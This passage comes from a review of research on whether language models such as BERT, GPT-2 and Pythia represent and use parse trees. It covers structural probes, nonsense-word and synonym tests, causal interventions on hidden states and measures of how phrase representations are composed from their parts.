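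They scored the structural probe by how well its distances matched the ranking of the distances in the tree, where 1 is a perfect match. One baseline ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links in training sentences of that length. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that joins each word to the next.

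Such crude baselines do well partly because there are so few possible trees. A five-word sentence has only 125 if we ignore the direction and type of the links, and some of these are much more common than others. If we include direction and type, there are more than a billion.

The drop suggests that the probes' scores on ordinary sentences depended partly on familiar words. It is hard to say how much, because nonsense words could also lower the scores in other ways. Language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, so "snarbs" might become "s", "nar" and "bs". In such cases, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first piece's vector, even though the plural ending is in the last piece. The network may not have carried information about the ending into that vector. It could also have computed the right tree but stored it in a form that a probe trained on ordinary words can't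 detect.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the probes may be at fault, and they draw no conclusion about how well BERT represents grammar. They wanted to train the probes on nonsense too, but they didn't have enough invented words.

BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points is arguably more informative than the fall. The meanings of the replaced words can't explain this lead, because their replacements have no meaning. BERT's vectors must therefore make some of the sentence's structure easier to recover than it would be from the words and their positions alone.

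### Swapping one real word for another

Using real words as replacements avoids some of these problems. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, replaced up to three words per sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They generated several versions at a time and, from each batch, kept the one whose tree had changed least according to an automatic parser. Of these, they recorded the one that lowered the probe's performance most.

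Replacing two words lowered UUAS by 11 to 28 points on average, depending on the vectors. The reported drop from replacing three words was more than 50%.

Their scores on the original sentences may matter more. GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give a word the same vector in every sentence, did only slightly worse than BERT and RoBERTa. Such vectors can't contain the tree of a particular sentence. The probes were neural networks with about 10 million parameters, so they probably did much of the parsing themselves, as Hewitt and Liang had warned could happen.

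For the same reason, the falls are weaker evidence about BERT than the title suggests. They are also worst cases, and some of the synonyms are very odd. "A windpipe cell already knows it's a windpipe cell" became "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle", which has the same structure. But "Drs. Ali work wonders" became "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", which has lost its verb, so the original tree no longer fits. By the parser's measure, the replacements changed the trees very little on average, but a search for the version that hurts the probe most is likely to favour the replacements that did change the tree. The experiment does show that a good score on ordinary text can be lost after a small change in vocabulary.

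### Distance, nesting and distracting nouns

The nonsense and synonym experiments changed the words and tried to keep the tree fixed. Diego-Simón and colleagues, in their 2025 study of the structural and Polar probes, instead used a small ordinary vocabulary and varied the structure. They trained both probes on English web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Besides ordinary sentences, they tested the probes on 80,000 generated ones of these kinds:

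- **Adverbs before the verb:** "The mouse quickly and silently moves."
- **Prepositional phrases:** "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves."
- **Clauses inside clauses:** "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves."
- **Clauses in a chain:** "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves."

In each case they checked whether the recovered tree contained the link between a subject and its verb.

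The adverbs push the subject and verb apart without adding another noun that could be mistaken for the subject. A distance of only three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because it also learns the types of links and so relies less on how close the words are.

To study depth separately, the researchers looked at the innermost clause of sentences like the third example, where "fox" and "protects" are always next to each other. Accuracy fell as this clause was nested more deeply. For these neighbouring words, the probes did no better than distances between the network's raw vectors. In ordinary text, accuracy again fell with distance and depth. About ten links below the root, the probes lost their advantage over the raw vectors.

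The distance between two words affects the probes' results more than the words' depth in the tree does. In nested clauses, the inner subject and verb are deeper in the tree than the outer pair but closer together in the sentence, and the probes found the inner link more often.

The Polar Probe got more trees wrong than right on sentences with a single prepositional phrase, like "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". The problem was milder in BERT, which can use words on both sides of each position.

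People make somewhat similar mistakes. A noun between the subject and the verb can lead them to choose or accept the wrong verb form. Ungrammatical verbs make the confusion worse, and the Polar Probe also made more errors when the verb was ungrammatical. In chains of clauses, it did better on the first and last clauses than on those in the middle, much as people remember the start and end of a list best. But people easily understand "The keys to the cabinet are big", and Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance superficial.

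The probe also made more errors when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differed, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". In the second sentence, "moves" fits only "mouse", which probably helps the probe link the two. Earlier studies had found that language models choose verb forms more confidently when the nouns match in number. Both findings can be true, because linking "moves" to "cat" in the first sentence would still give the right verb form.

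A wrong tree from a probe therefore needn't mean that the model gets the sentence wrong. In the *Derivational Probing* study, BERT almost always preferred the correct verb even though another noun came between it and the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons why a probe might fail where a model succeeds. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour such links, and a linear probe will distort any structure that the network stores non-linearly. The network's own representation may also be wrong. Their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

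Surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it, had little effect on how well the probes did. The researchers infer that the probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep links. The unexpected words here were real, as they are in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", whereas Jabberwocky sentences contain invented words such as "snarb". This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The weak effect of surprisal therefore gives some support to the reply that unfamiliar word forms caused part of the drop in performance on Jabberwocky sentences, though nobody tested this directly.

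### One dependency tree, two structures

If the distances reflected only the dependency tree, they should be the same for any two sentences with the same tree. *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) tested this with pairs like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him".

Generative syntax, the tradition that began with Chomsky, gives these sentences different structures. "Wanted" combines with a full clause that has its own silent subject, roughly "they wanted [they to annoy him]". "Seemed" combines with a smaller clause, whose subject has moved to the front of the sentence. The tree for "wanted" therefore has an extra layer between "they" and the words of the lower clause.

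The difference affects meaning. In the sentence with "wanted", "they" are the people who want something and who would do the annoying. With "seemed", they only do the annoying. Putting sentences in the passive shows the difference, as it did with "expected" and "persuaded". "The actor seemed to thank the chef" means much the same as "The chef seemed to be thanked by the actor". But "The actor wanted to thank the chef" is about the actor's wishes, while "The chef wanted to be thanked by the actor" is about the chef's.

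Kennedy trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees for eight models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the newer Qwen2.5. She used them to measure distances between words in 33,120 sentences, built from six verbs of each kind. If the extra layer affects the distances, "they" should be farther from every word in the lower clause with verbs like "wanted". The distance between "annoy" and "him" should stay the same, since both are inside that clause.

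| Pair of words | Distance in the dependency tree | Verbs like "wanted" | Verbs like "seemed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they–annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they–to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they–him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy–him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The averages fit the prediction, and the first three differences are statistically significant. But when Kennedy analysed the eight models separately, the difference for "to" was significant in only two. This is puzzling, because "to" is below the extra layer just as "annoy" and "him" are. Kennedy suspects that "to" has too little meaning of its own for its vector to reflect the structure in the usual way.

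She also acknowledges another explanation, that "wanted" gives its subject an additional role in the meaning. This may fit the results better. With "seemed", "they" takes part only in the annoying, so if distance partly reflects who takes part in which event, "they" should be closer to "annoy" and "him". The word "to" probably wouldn't move much, because it doesn't stand for a participant or an event.

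Kennedy argues that separating syntax from semantics shouldn't be the main goal, since the two interact. But the two explanations have different consequences here. An extra layer would mean the network represents more grammar than the dependency tree contains, while an extra role would mean the probe's distances partly measure meaning, as the fall on Jabberwocky sentences also suggests. Either way, the distances reflect something relevant to interpretation that the probe's training trees don't contain. The effect is small, about a fifth of a link, and doesn't show how the model arrived at the interpretation.

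Kennedy proposes testing other constructions to find out whether clause size matters in general. In preliminary work on questions like "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", she found that the distance between "what" and the lower verb grew with the size of the clause. These questions also differ in their main verbs, so meaning could again affect the distance.

### How much does "readable" claim?

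Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that led Hewitt and Liang to control tasks. In their view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the vectors. What matters is how much information the vectors contain about a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is a subject or an object:

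I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property, R is the vector, H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we know the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Every probe underestimates, on average, the information the vector carries about the property, so researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

Suppose we know only that someone said either "The actor thanked the chef" or "The chef thanked the actor", with equal probability. We then have one bit of uncertainty about whether "chef" is the subject. Reading the sentence removes that uncertainty, and so do BERT's vectors, as long as they differ between the two sentences. The word "chef" alone doesn't reduce it, because it appears in both sentences.

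Pimentel and colleagues use the same reasoning to reach a more general result. A network computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences have the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much. In this sense, grammar can be read from almost any network, even one with random weights.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much BERT's vectors add to what the word alone reveals. For the types of dependency links, they estimated a gain of at most 12% across the eleven languages they studied, though every language showed some gain. Words often have a usual role, so the type of link is easy to guess from the word alone. The gain could be much larger for the links themselves, because the structural probe does so badly on word vectors without context.

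The claim that a parse tree can be read from a network is meaningful only if we specify how simple the probe is, what baseline it beats and on which sentences. For BERT and several later models, a linear probe recovers many of the links in the parse trees of ordinary English sentences, far more than it recovers from word order or from a network with random weights. The evidence is much weaker for words that are far apart or deep in the tree, and for sentences with unfamiliar words. Knowing the words also seems to help the probe, so its tree can't serve as independent evidence that the network first completes a grammatical analysis and then uses it to work out the meaning.

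## Do models use the tree information they carry?

A model's hidden states can contain information about a parse tree that the model never uses. Millière, drawing on work by Shea and Harding, gives three conditions that a pattern of activity must meet to count as representing a grammatical feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the model must use that information to succeed at its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the feature on some inputs.

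A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. To test the second, researchers remove the tree information and see whether the model gets worse at the task. To test the third, they shift the hidden states so that the probe's prediction moves closer to the truth, and see whether the model gets better. For example, a model might continue "The actor who thanked the chefs" with "are". If changing its hidden states to mark "actor" as the subject makes it switch to "is", it was probably relying on a mistaken analysis.

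### Do models with more readable trees do better at grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the models whose trees are easiest to read are also the best at grammar, as they might be if models rely on their trees. The study compared openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters, without intervening on any of them. Of the 32 models, 21 predict the next word, like GPT-2 and Llama, and the rest are similar to BERT or belong to the T5 family, which has one part for reading text and another for writing it.

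They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. For example, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "aggravates" is not. A model gets the pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The 67 sets of 1,000 pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

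To find the trees, Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes on newspaper sentences. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the orthogonal structural probe, rotates the hidden states and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. The third, the head word probe, picks out the word that each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of the links. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's initial vector, which doesn't depend on context, from its hidden state. They then ran each model's best probes on the acceptable sentence of every pair.

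Even if the two scores rose together, the tree might not be the reason, because some models may just have better hidden states, which would help with both probing and grammar. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to syntax. It predicts the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which ignore context, and uses only pairs with the same part of speech.

They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

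grammar score = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in grammar scores that the probe score accounts for, and it can fall slightly below zero when the probe score doesn't help predict them. Models whose UUAS was 10 points higher scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, which could easily be chance. The only significant slope was for a control probe, and it was tiny.

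Agarwal and colleagues also analysed each of the 13 phenomena separately. A syntactic probe predicted grammar scores for only one of them, anaphor agreement, which requires words like "himself" and "themselves" to match the people they refer to. The structural probe accounted for about 27% of the differences between models, the orthogonal probe for 36%, and the head word probe for almost none. For subject-verb agreement, where we would expect the tree to matter a great deal, all three slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

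The researchers suspect that the anaphor result is spurious. The control probe, which was designed to ignore syntax, did about as well at predicting scores on irregular verb forms (as in "The actor broken the glass"). This shows that spurious correlations occur, but it doesn't explain the anaphor result. The control probe didn't predict anaphor agreement, and the two syntactic probes still predicted it after the researchers added the control to the regression. But those two probes are so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence.

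### The link that matters for the verb

UUAS counts every link in the tree equally, but in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", only the link between "prints" and "aggravate" determines the verb form. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran another test on four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on subject-verb agreement and two on sentences with a displaced "who" or "what". For each pair, they checked whether the probe found the critical link and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence.

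In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. In the other pairs, the model either chose the wrong sentence even though the probe found the link, or chose the right one even though the probe missed it.

That is about what a coin toss would give, but the match rate depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. If a model gets half the pairs right, and its successes are unrelated to the probe's, the outcomes will match in 50% of cases however good the probe is. If the model and the probe are each right 90% of the time, they will match in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if they are unrelated. The low match rates therefore give no sign that the link matters, but a high match rate on easier pairs wouldn't have shown that it does.

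Agarwal and colleagues also made a comparison within each model, which avoids this problem. They tested whether UUAS was higher for sentences in pairs the model got right than for those in pairs it got wrong. It was significantly higher for at least five of the 32 models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

### What the missing correlation leaves open

These results suggest that probes are a poor way to estimate how good a model is at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tests like BLiMP remain the gold standard for this, which seems right.

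Models could be using their trees even if UUAS doesn't predict their grammar scores. Two models might both find the subject by following the tree, and both choose the right verb in 95% of pairs. If one stores its tree in a form that a linear probe can easily read and the other stores part of it non-linearly, their UUAS might be 80% and 65%. In a large collection of such models, UUAS wouldn't predict the grammar scores at all, even though every model used its tree for every sentence.

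The comparisons within a single model come closer to testing whether the model uses the tree, but they still depend on the probe recovering the tree correctly. When a subject is a few words away from its verb, for example, the probe may get the tree wrong while the model has it right. The two outcomes then won't match, whether or not the model uses the tree.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that models use their trees, because more training could improve the trees and the grammar separately. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did no interventions, and say their mostly negative results leave no correlation whose causes they could investigate. But the two imaginary models show that a model can use its trees without producing a correlation between models, so the lack of one isn't a good reason to stop.

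### Removing or changing part of the tree

By then, researchers had been intervening on grammatical information for several years. Millière describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used the activations of an LSTM, an older type of network, to train a probe to predict whether a subject was singular or plural. When the network chose the wrong verb form, they changed its activations to move the probe's prediction slightly towards the correct answer. The network then got more verbs right, so the experiment meets the third condition.

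Elazar and colleagues tested the second condition with amnesic probing. They removed information about a feature, such as words' parts of speech, and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Features that a probe could predict accurately didn't always matter much to the model's performance. Lasri and colleagues later used a similar method on grammatical number in BERT and found that agreement got worse in step with the loss of information.

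Both features belong to single words. Ravfogel and colleagues came closer to the tree itself by changing BERT's information about which words are inside a relative clause. In "The actor who thanked the chefs", "chefs" is inside the clause, so it can't be the subject of the next verb. The verb forms BERT predicted then changed in the way expected from English grammar. BERT therefore uses at least this part of the tree for agreement.

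Tucker, Qian and Levy went further in 2021 and tried to replace the tree of an entire sentence. They used sentences with two possible trees, such as this one, where BERT has to fill in the blank:

The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall.

If the blank is "was", the sentence joins two clauses, and only the dog is tall. If it is "were", the man saw that the girl and the dog were both tall. BERT's hidden states should match one tree more closely than the other, and the researchers wanted to shift them towards whichever tree they chose.

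The method starts with a probe p that predicts the tree from the hidden states z. The researchers make a copy of the hidden states, z′, and change it in small steps until the probe predicts the desired tree, s′:

z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(p(z′), s′)

L measures how far the probe's prediction is from the desired tree, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of each step. The result is a counterfactual embedding, an estimate of what the hidden states would have been under the other tree. The researchers then pass it through the rest of the model and see which word the model predicts.

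BERT's preferences did change with the tree. But when they tried the method on a version of BERT further trained to answer questions, its answers didn't change in the same way. It looked as if a model could use the tree to fill in a blank but not to answer a question about the sentence.

### Why the question-answering model seemed to ignore syntax

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues suspected that the method had missed something, because a model might store the same information about the tree in two places and the probe might have learned to read only one.

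As a toy example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers that both record whether the subject of "tall" is plural (1) or singular (−1). For a plural subject, the state is (1, 1). The model uses only the first number, but the probe has learned to use only the second. To make the subject singular, the researchers change the state until the probe's prediction changes, which gives (1, −1). The first number is still 1, so the model's answer stays the same. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

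Tucker and colleagues tested whether BERT stores information twice by splitting its hidden states, which have 768 numbers each, into two halves. They estimated how much each half reveals about a word's depth in the tree. In the original BERT, the first half carried 2.2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6 and the whole state 2.7. If the halves had carried separate information, the total would have been about 4.8. The overlap was even greater in the question-answering model, where the figures were 2.7, 2.8 and 2.8. The same information about depth is clearly present more than once, though some of the overlap may come from information about the words themselves, since words like "the" tend to sit low in any tree.

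Their solution was the dropout probe. During training, the probe receives each hidden state with randomly chosen numbers set to zero, and the choice keeps changing. Relying on a single number would often fail, so the probe learns to use every copy. In the toy example, the researchers would then have to change the state to (−1, −1) to make the probe predict a singular subject, which would also change the model's answer. They switch dropout off when they create the counterfactual embeddings.

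They tried both of Hewitt and Manning's probes, distance and depth, with three-layer neural networks in place of linear maps. In the original BERT, the distance probe had some effect without dropout, but the depth probe had little or none. With dropout, both had much larger effects. This was also true of garden-path sentences, which tend to mislead readers at first, like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". The blank could be "she" if the dog scratched the vet, or "quickly" if the vet ran.

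The question-answering model now responded as well. One set of test items used texts like "I saw the men and the women were tall", followed by the question "Who was tall?" The model answers by selecting a stretch of the text. When the researchers moved its hidden states towards the tree in which both groups were tall, it became more likely to start its answer at "the men". Moving them towards the other tree had the opposite effect. The effects were smaller for sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by a question about who had the telescope, and for sentences with an ambiguous relative clause.

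Redundancy may not fully explain the earlier failure. Tucker and colleagues also trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data, while the 2021 study stopped at 30. With the longer training, even a distance probe without dropout had a small effect on the question-answering model. Dropout still increased the effects considerably, even though it made the probes worse at parsing.

The intervention may change more than the tree, because it changes whatever the probe relies on, and the experiments with nonsense words suggest that probes rely partly on familiar words. In the sentence about the girl and the dog, the two trees also differ in whether the subject of the missing verb is singular or plural. BERT might therefore switch to "were" because the intervention changed the number of the subject rather than the links between the words. The telescope sentences are better in this respect,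 because both possible owners are singular, but they showed a weaker effect.

### Fillers and gaps

Another group of experiments changes one well-defined piece of grammatical information. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked" even though it comes before the subject. Linguists call "who" the filler, and the empty position after "liked" the gap. A model should predict that this sentence ends after "liked", but after "I know that the man liked", it should predict an object, such as "him".

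Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain fillers and gaps. Many linguistic theories treat them as cases of the same underlying structure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examines whether language models do the same. If they do, researchers should be able to take the information that a filler is present from one construction and insert it into another.

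They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for a single direction in the space of hidden states that carries the relevant information. Let s be the hidden state at some position in a sentence with a filler, b the hidden state at the same position in a sentence without one, and a the direction, with length 1. The intervention replaces b with

b + ((s − b) · a) a

The swap replaces b's value along a with s's value along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. With b = (2, 1), s = (5, 3) and a = (1, 0), the result is (5, 1). The researchers keep the model fixed and adjust a until the swap makes the model predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

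They measure the effect as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Suppose the model originally gives "him" nine times the probability of a full stop, and after the swap gives the full stop nine times the probability of "him". The odds have changed by a factor of 81, so the score is about 4.4.

Boguraev and colleagues studied seven constructions in models from the Pythia family, including questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). In one experiment, they found the direction using six of the constructions and tested it on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, the direction worked significantly better on the seventh construction than on two control tasks at every position from the filler to the verb.

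One of these controls was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but has no gap. The other compared verbs like "liked", which need an object, with verbs like "ran", which don't. The second control is important because a direction that just made full stops more likely would have worked there too.

The transfer was stronger when both sentences had the same kind of filler, either a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), although this difference isn't supposed to affect the structure. Rarer constructions tended to gain more from directions learned on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the study covered only seven constructions and found some clear exceptions. Relative clauses, for example, were the most common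 construction but transferred poorly to the others.

They also tested sentences in which the filler and the gap are in different clauses, like "I know who the man said that the boy liked". A direction learned from single clauses worked at first, since the two kinds of sentence begin the same way. Its effect was much weaker at "said", then gradually recovered and was clear again at "liked". If the models followed the grammatical rule exactly, the extra clause should have made less difference.

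Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of this experiment on a much smaller model. Its training text, about 100 million words, was meant to resemble what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They used the same kind of score for questions and topicalization:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
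| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The direction transferred both ways, but it worked better within each construction. Desai and Nair had expected more transfer from questions, which are common, to topicalization, which is rare. They found the opposite, and the difference disappeared when the model had more training. The effects were weak (about 3) after 10 million words, which is roughly what children have heard between the ages of two and five. Children show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at about 18 months. So the model ends up with partly shared information about fillers, but it needs many more words than a child does.

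### Is the shared direction an artefact of training?

Researchers have to train DAS, as they do probes, so with enough freedom it might find a direction that works only for the words and sentence patterns in its training data. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this by finding a direction with one set of words and templates and trying it on sentences with different ones. The direction didn't carry over well.

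The researchers therefore relied mainly on activation patching, which requires no training. They run the model on two sentences, such as one with "who" and one with "that". They then replace one component's output in the second run with its output from the first and see how the prediction changes. The components include attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pass information from one word to another. The results were similar for familiar and unfamiliar words.

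Kumon and Yanaka found a shared mechanism for fillers and gaps in all seven constructions. In Pythia 1B, the early layers process the filler. Three attention heads in the middle layers then pass much of the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism for these constructions. A control task in which the model had to name the country of a capital city gave a different pattern.

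For negative polarity items, by contrast, they found that the important components differed from one kind of context to another. These items are words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation, a question, a conditional or a superlative. For example, "No student liked any" is a good start to a sentence, but "The student liked any" usually isn't. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the components differ because the contexts depend on meaning as well as structure.

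The finding for fillers supports Boguraev and colleagues' main conclusion, because patching can't overfit the way DAS can. The exact amounts of transfer between constructions and the patterns of frequency and animacy are less secure because they come from DAS alone.

Kumon and Yanaka then tested whether the three heads matter on sentences other than the researchers' own. They multiplied the heads' outputs by various factors and ran Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Increasing the outputs by up to 50% improved most of the filler-gap scores that weren't already near their maximum. Scores also rose for other phenomena, including negative polarity items and agreement across a distracting noun. The improvement on negative polarity items is surprising because patching had found no shared mechanism for them. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may more generally help connect words according to the sentence's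 structure.

That would bring the heads closer to the parse tree, but none of these experiments shows that the model uses a complete tree. The direction that DAS finds encodes only whether there is a filler. A model could pass this information forward from "who" until it reaches a verb without an object, and leave the rest of the sentence unanalysed.

The same is true of subject-verb agreement. Millière describes a study in which Marks and colleagues found small groups of components that explain much of how a tiny Pythia model chooses verb forms. The model detects whether the main subject is singular or plural, detects when a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins, and carries the subject's number past that clause or phrase to the verb. It uses grammatical structure but may need only a small part of the tree.

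### Predicting a word and understanding a sentence

The filler-gap experiments measure whether the model predicts an object or something else, such as the end of the sentence. To predict correctly after "I know who the man liked", the model needs to register that "who" has not yet been matched to a position in the sentence, but it doesn't need to work out that "who" stands for the person the man liked. Likewise, it can choose between "was" and "were" without working out who is tall. There is strong evidence that models use grammatical information in these ways to predict words.

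Asking a model questions about a sentence is a better test of whether it uses the tree to interpret the sentence. In Tucker and colleagues' telescope example, both trees have the same words, so only the tree determines who has the telescope. Changing the hidden states changed the answer, so the question-answering model seems to use tree information for interpretation as well.

Tucker and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes. They wrote 288 items like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet, while "were" would point to the keys. When they moved the hidden states at layer 4 towards the correct tree, the model's answers improved. This suggests, by Millière's third condition, that the model had relied on wrong trees for some of these sentences. The improvement disappeared in some of the more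 extreme settings, possibly because the changed hidden states no longer resembled those the model normally produces.

They found no such effect in two versions of BERT trained further on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. One test item paired a sentence about keys in cabinets "which are green" with the statement "The keys are green." Both models always answered that the statement followed, and changing the tree never shifted their probabilities by more than one percentage point.

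Tucker and colleagues conclude that these models may not use syntax. Their evidence is weaker for one of the two models, which had trained on examples designed to teach it not to rely on shortcuts. It correctly judged 99% of items like "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't imply "The actor danced". Giving it the correct tree for such sentences didn't change its accuracy, but there was almost no room for improvement. Giving it the wrong tree would have been more informative. The other model always classified the second sentence as following from the first, so it was right only half the time. The correct tree could have improved its accuracy but didn't.

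Kumon and Yanaka found some evidence to the contrary. Pythia 1B did better on the same benchmark of misleading inferences when they strengthened the three attention heads they had identified with fillers and gaps. The heads that help the model predict words may therefore also help it judge what follows from a sentence. However, strengthening a head amplifies everything it passes on, so the improvement may not come from grammatical information.

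Whether a model uses its tree for interpretation thus seems to depend on the task and its training, even among models that all started as BERT. The positive results do not test the third claim, that the model combines meanings in the order of the tree. A model can answer "Who was tall?" by finding the subject of "were tall" and copying it from the text, without first building a meaning for "the men and the women".

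## Is a phrase's representation built from the representations of its parts?

To test whether a network follows the tree, researchers usually check whether they can predict the vector for a phrase like "thanked the chef" from the vectors for "thanked" and "the chef". Let r(x) be the vector for a phrase x whose parts are a and b. If the network composes along the tree, there should be a function f such that

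r(x) = f(r(a), r(b))

The same f has to work for all phrases, or at least all phrases of one grammatical type, including phrases the researchers didn't use to find it. Otherwise f could just be a list of phrases and their vectors, like Zadrozny's lookup tables.

### Tree reconstruction error

A real network's vectors are unlikely to fit the equation exactly, so Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures how far they miss. The researcher first chooses a way of combining vectors, such as adding them, and a distance. A search then finds vectors for the individual words that, combined along each phrase's tree, come as close as possible to the network's own phrase vectors. The tree reconstruction error (TRE) is the average distance that remains:

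TRE = (1/n) Σᵢ δ(r(xᵢ), r̂(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of phrases, δ is the distance, and r̂(xᵢ) is the vector built up from the words of phrase xᵢ.

Suppose a network represents each phrase by two numbers, one for temperature and one for how far the thing is from being food:

- hot soup: (2, 1)
- cold soup: (0, 1)
- hot dog: (2, 5)
- cold dog: (0, 5)

Addition fits these perfectly, with "hot" as (2, 0), "cold" as (0, 0), "soup" as (0, 1) and "dog" as (0, 5), so the error is 0. But if the network represents "hot dog" as the sausage, the phrase's vector will be more like (2, 1), and no choice of word vectors fits all four phrases. The best fit is off by 1 in the second number for every phrase, which gives a TRE of 1 if we use squared distances. Because the error is the same for all four phrases, we can't tell which one is the exception. If we added many other phrases with "hot" and "dog", they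 would determine the vectors for those two words, and most of the error would be on "hot dog".

A low error doesn't always show that a phrase's representation is built from those of its parts. Andreas proves that if we allow any way of combining vectors, at least one will bring the error to 0, provided no two inputs share a tree. A network that gave every phrase the same vector would also have a low error. When Andreas trained pairs of networks to communicate about coloured shapes, many of the codes with low errors came from trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever the shapes were.

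We also can't use addition to find out which tree a network follows. The sum of "actor", "thanked" and "chef" is the same for "The actor thanked the chef" and "The chef thanked the actor", and it doesn't depend on how we bracket the words. Andreas ran into the first problem with the shapes, because addition can't distinguish a green square and a blue triangle from a green triangle and a blue square. Andreas solved this by multiplying the two parts by different matrices before adding them, f(u, v) = Au + Bv, which makes both order and bracketing matter.

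### Phrases with the same words

"Law school" and "school law" contain the same words but mean different things. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) used such pairs to test whether a phrase's vector captures more than its individual words. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models on 3,345 pairs of phrases whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 1, and checked whether the cosine similarity between the two phrases' vectors correlated with the ratings.

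Across all the pairs, the models' similarity scores correlated well with human ratings, especially when the researchers averaged the vectors of a phrase's words. They then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same two words in opposite orders. People rate some of these pairs as similar ("adult female" and "female adult", 0.81) and others as less so ("law school" and "school law", 0.38). On these pairs the correlations fell sharply for every model, often to about zero, so the earlier high correlations had come largely from word overlap.

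However, in the later layers of RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), the correlation stayed comparatively high for the special token that the models add at the start of the input. Placing the phrases in sentences also raised the correlation, most of all in the final layers of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model.

Cosine similarity weights every direction in the vectors equally, so it could miss a small part that holds the composed meaning. Yu and Ettinger also trained a paraphrase classifier, which could learn to pick out such a part. In the controlled version, the two phrases in every pair shared exactly half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" is a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure". Performance again dropped dramatically, according to the summary in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in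 Transformers* (2021).

### Predicting a phrase from its two halves

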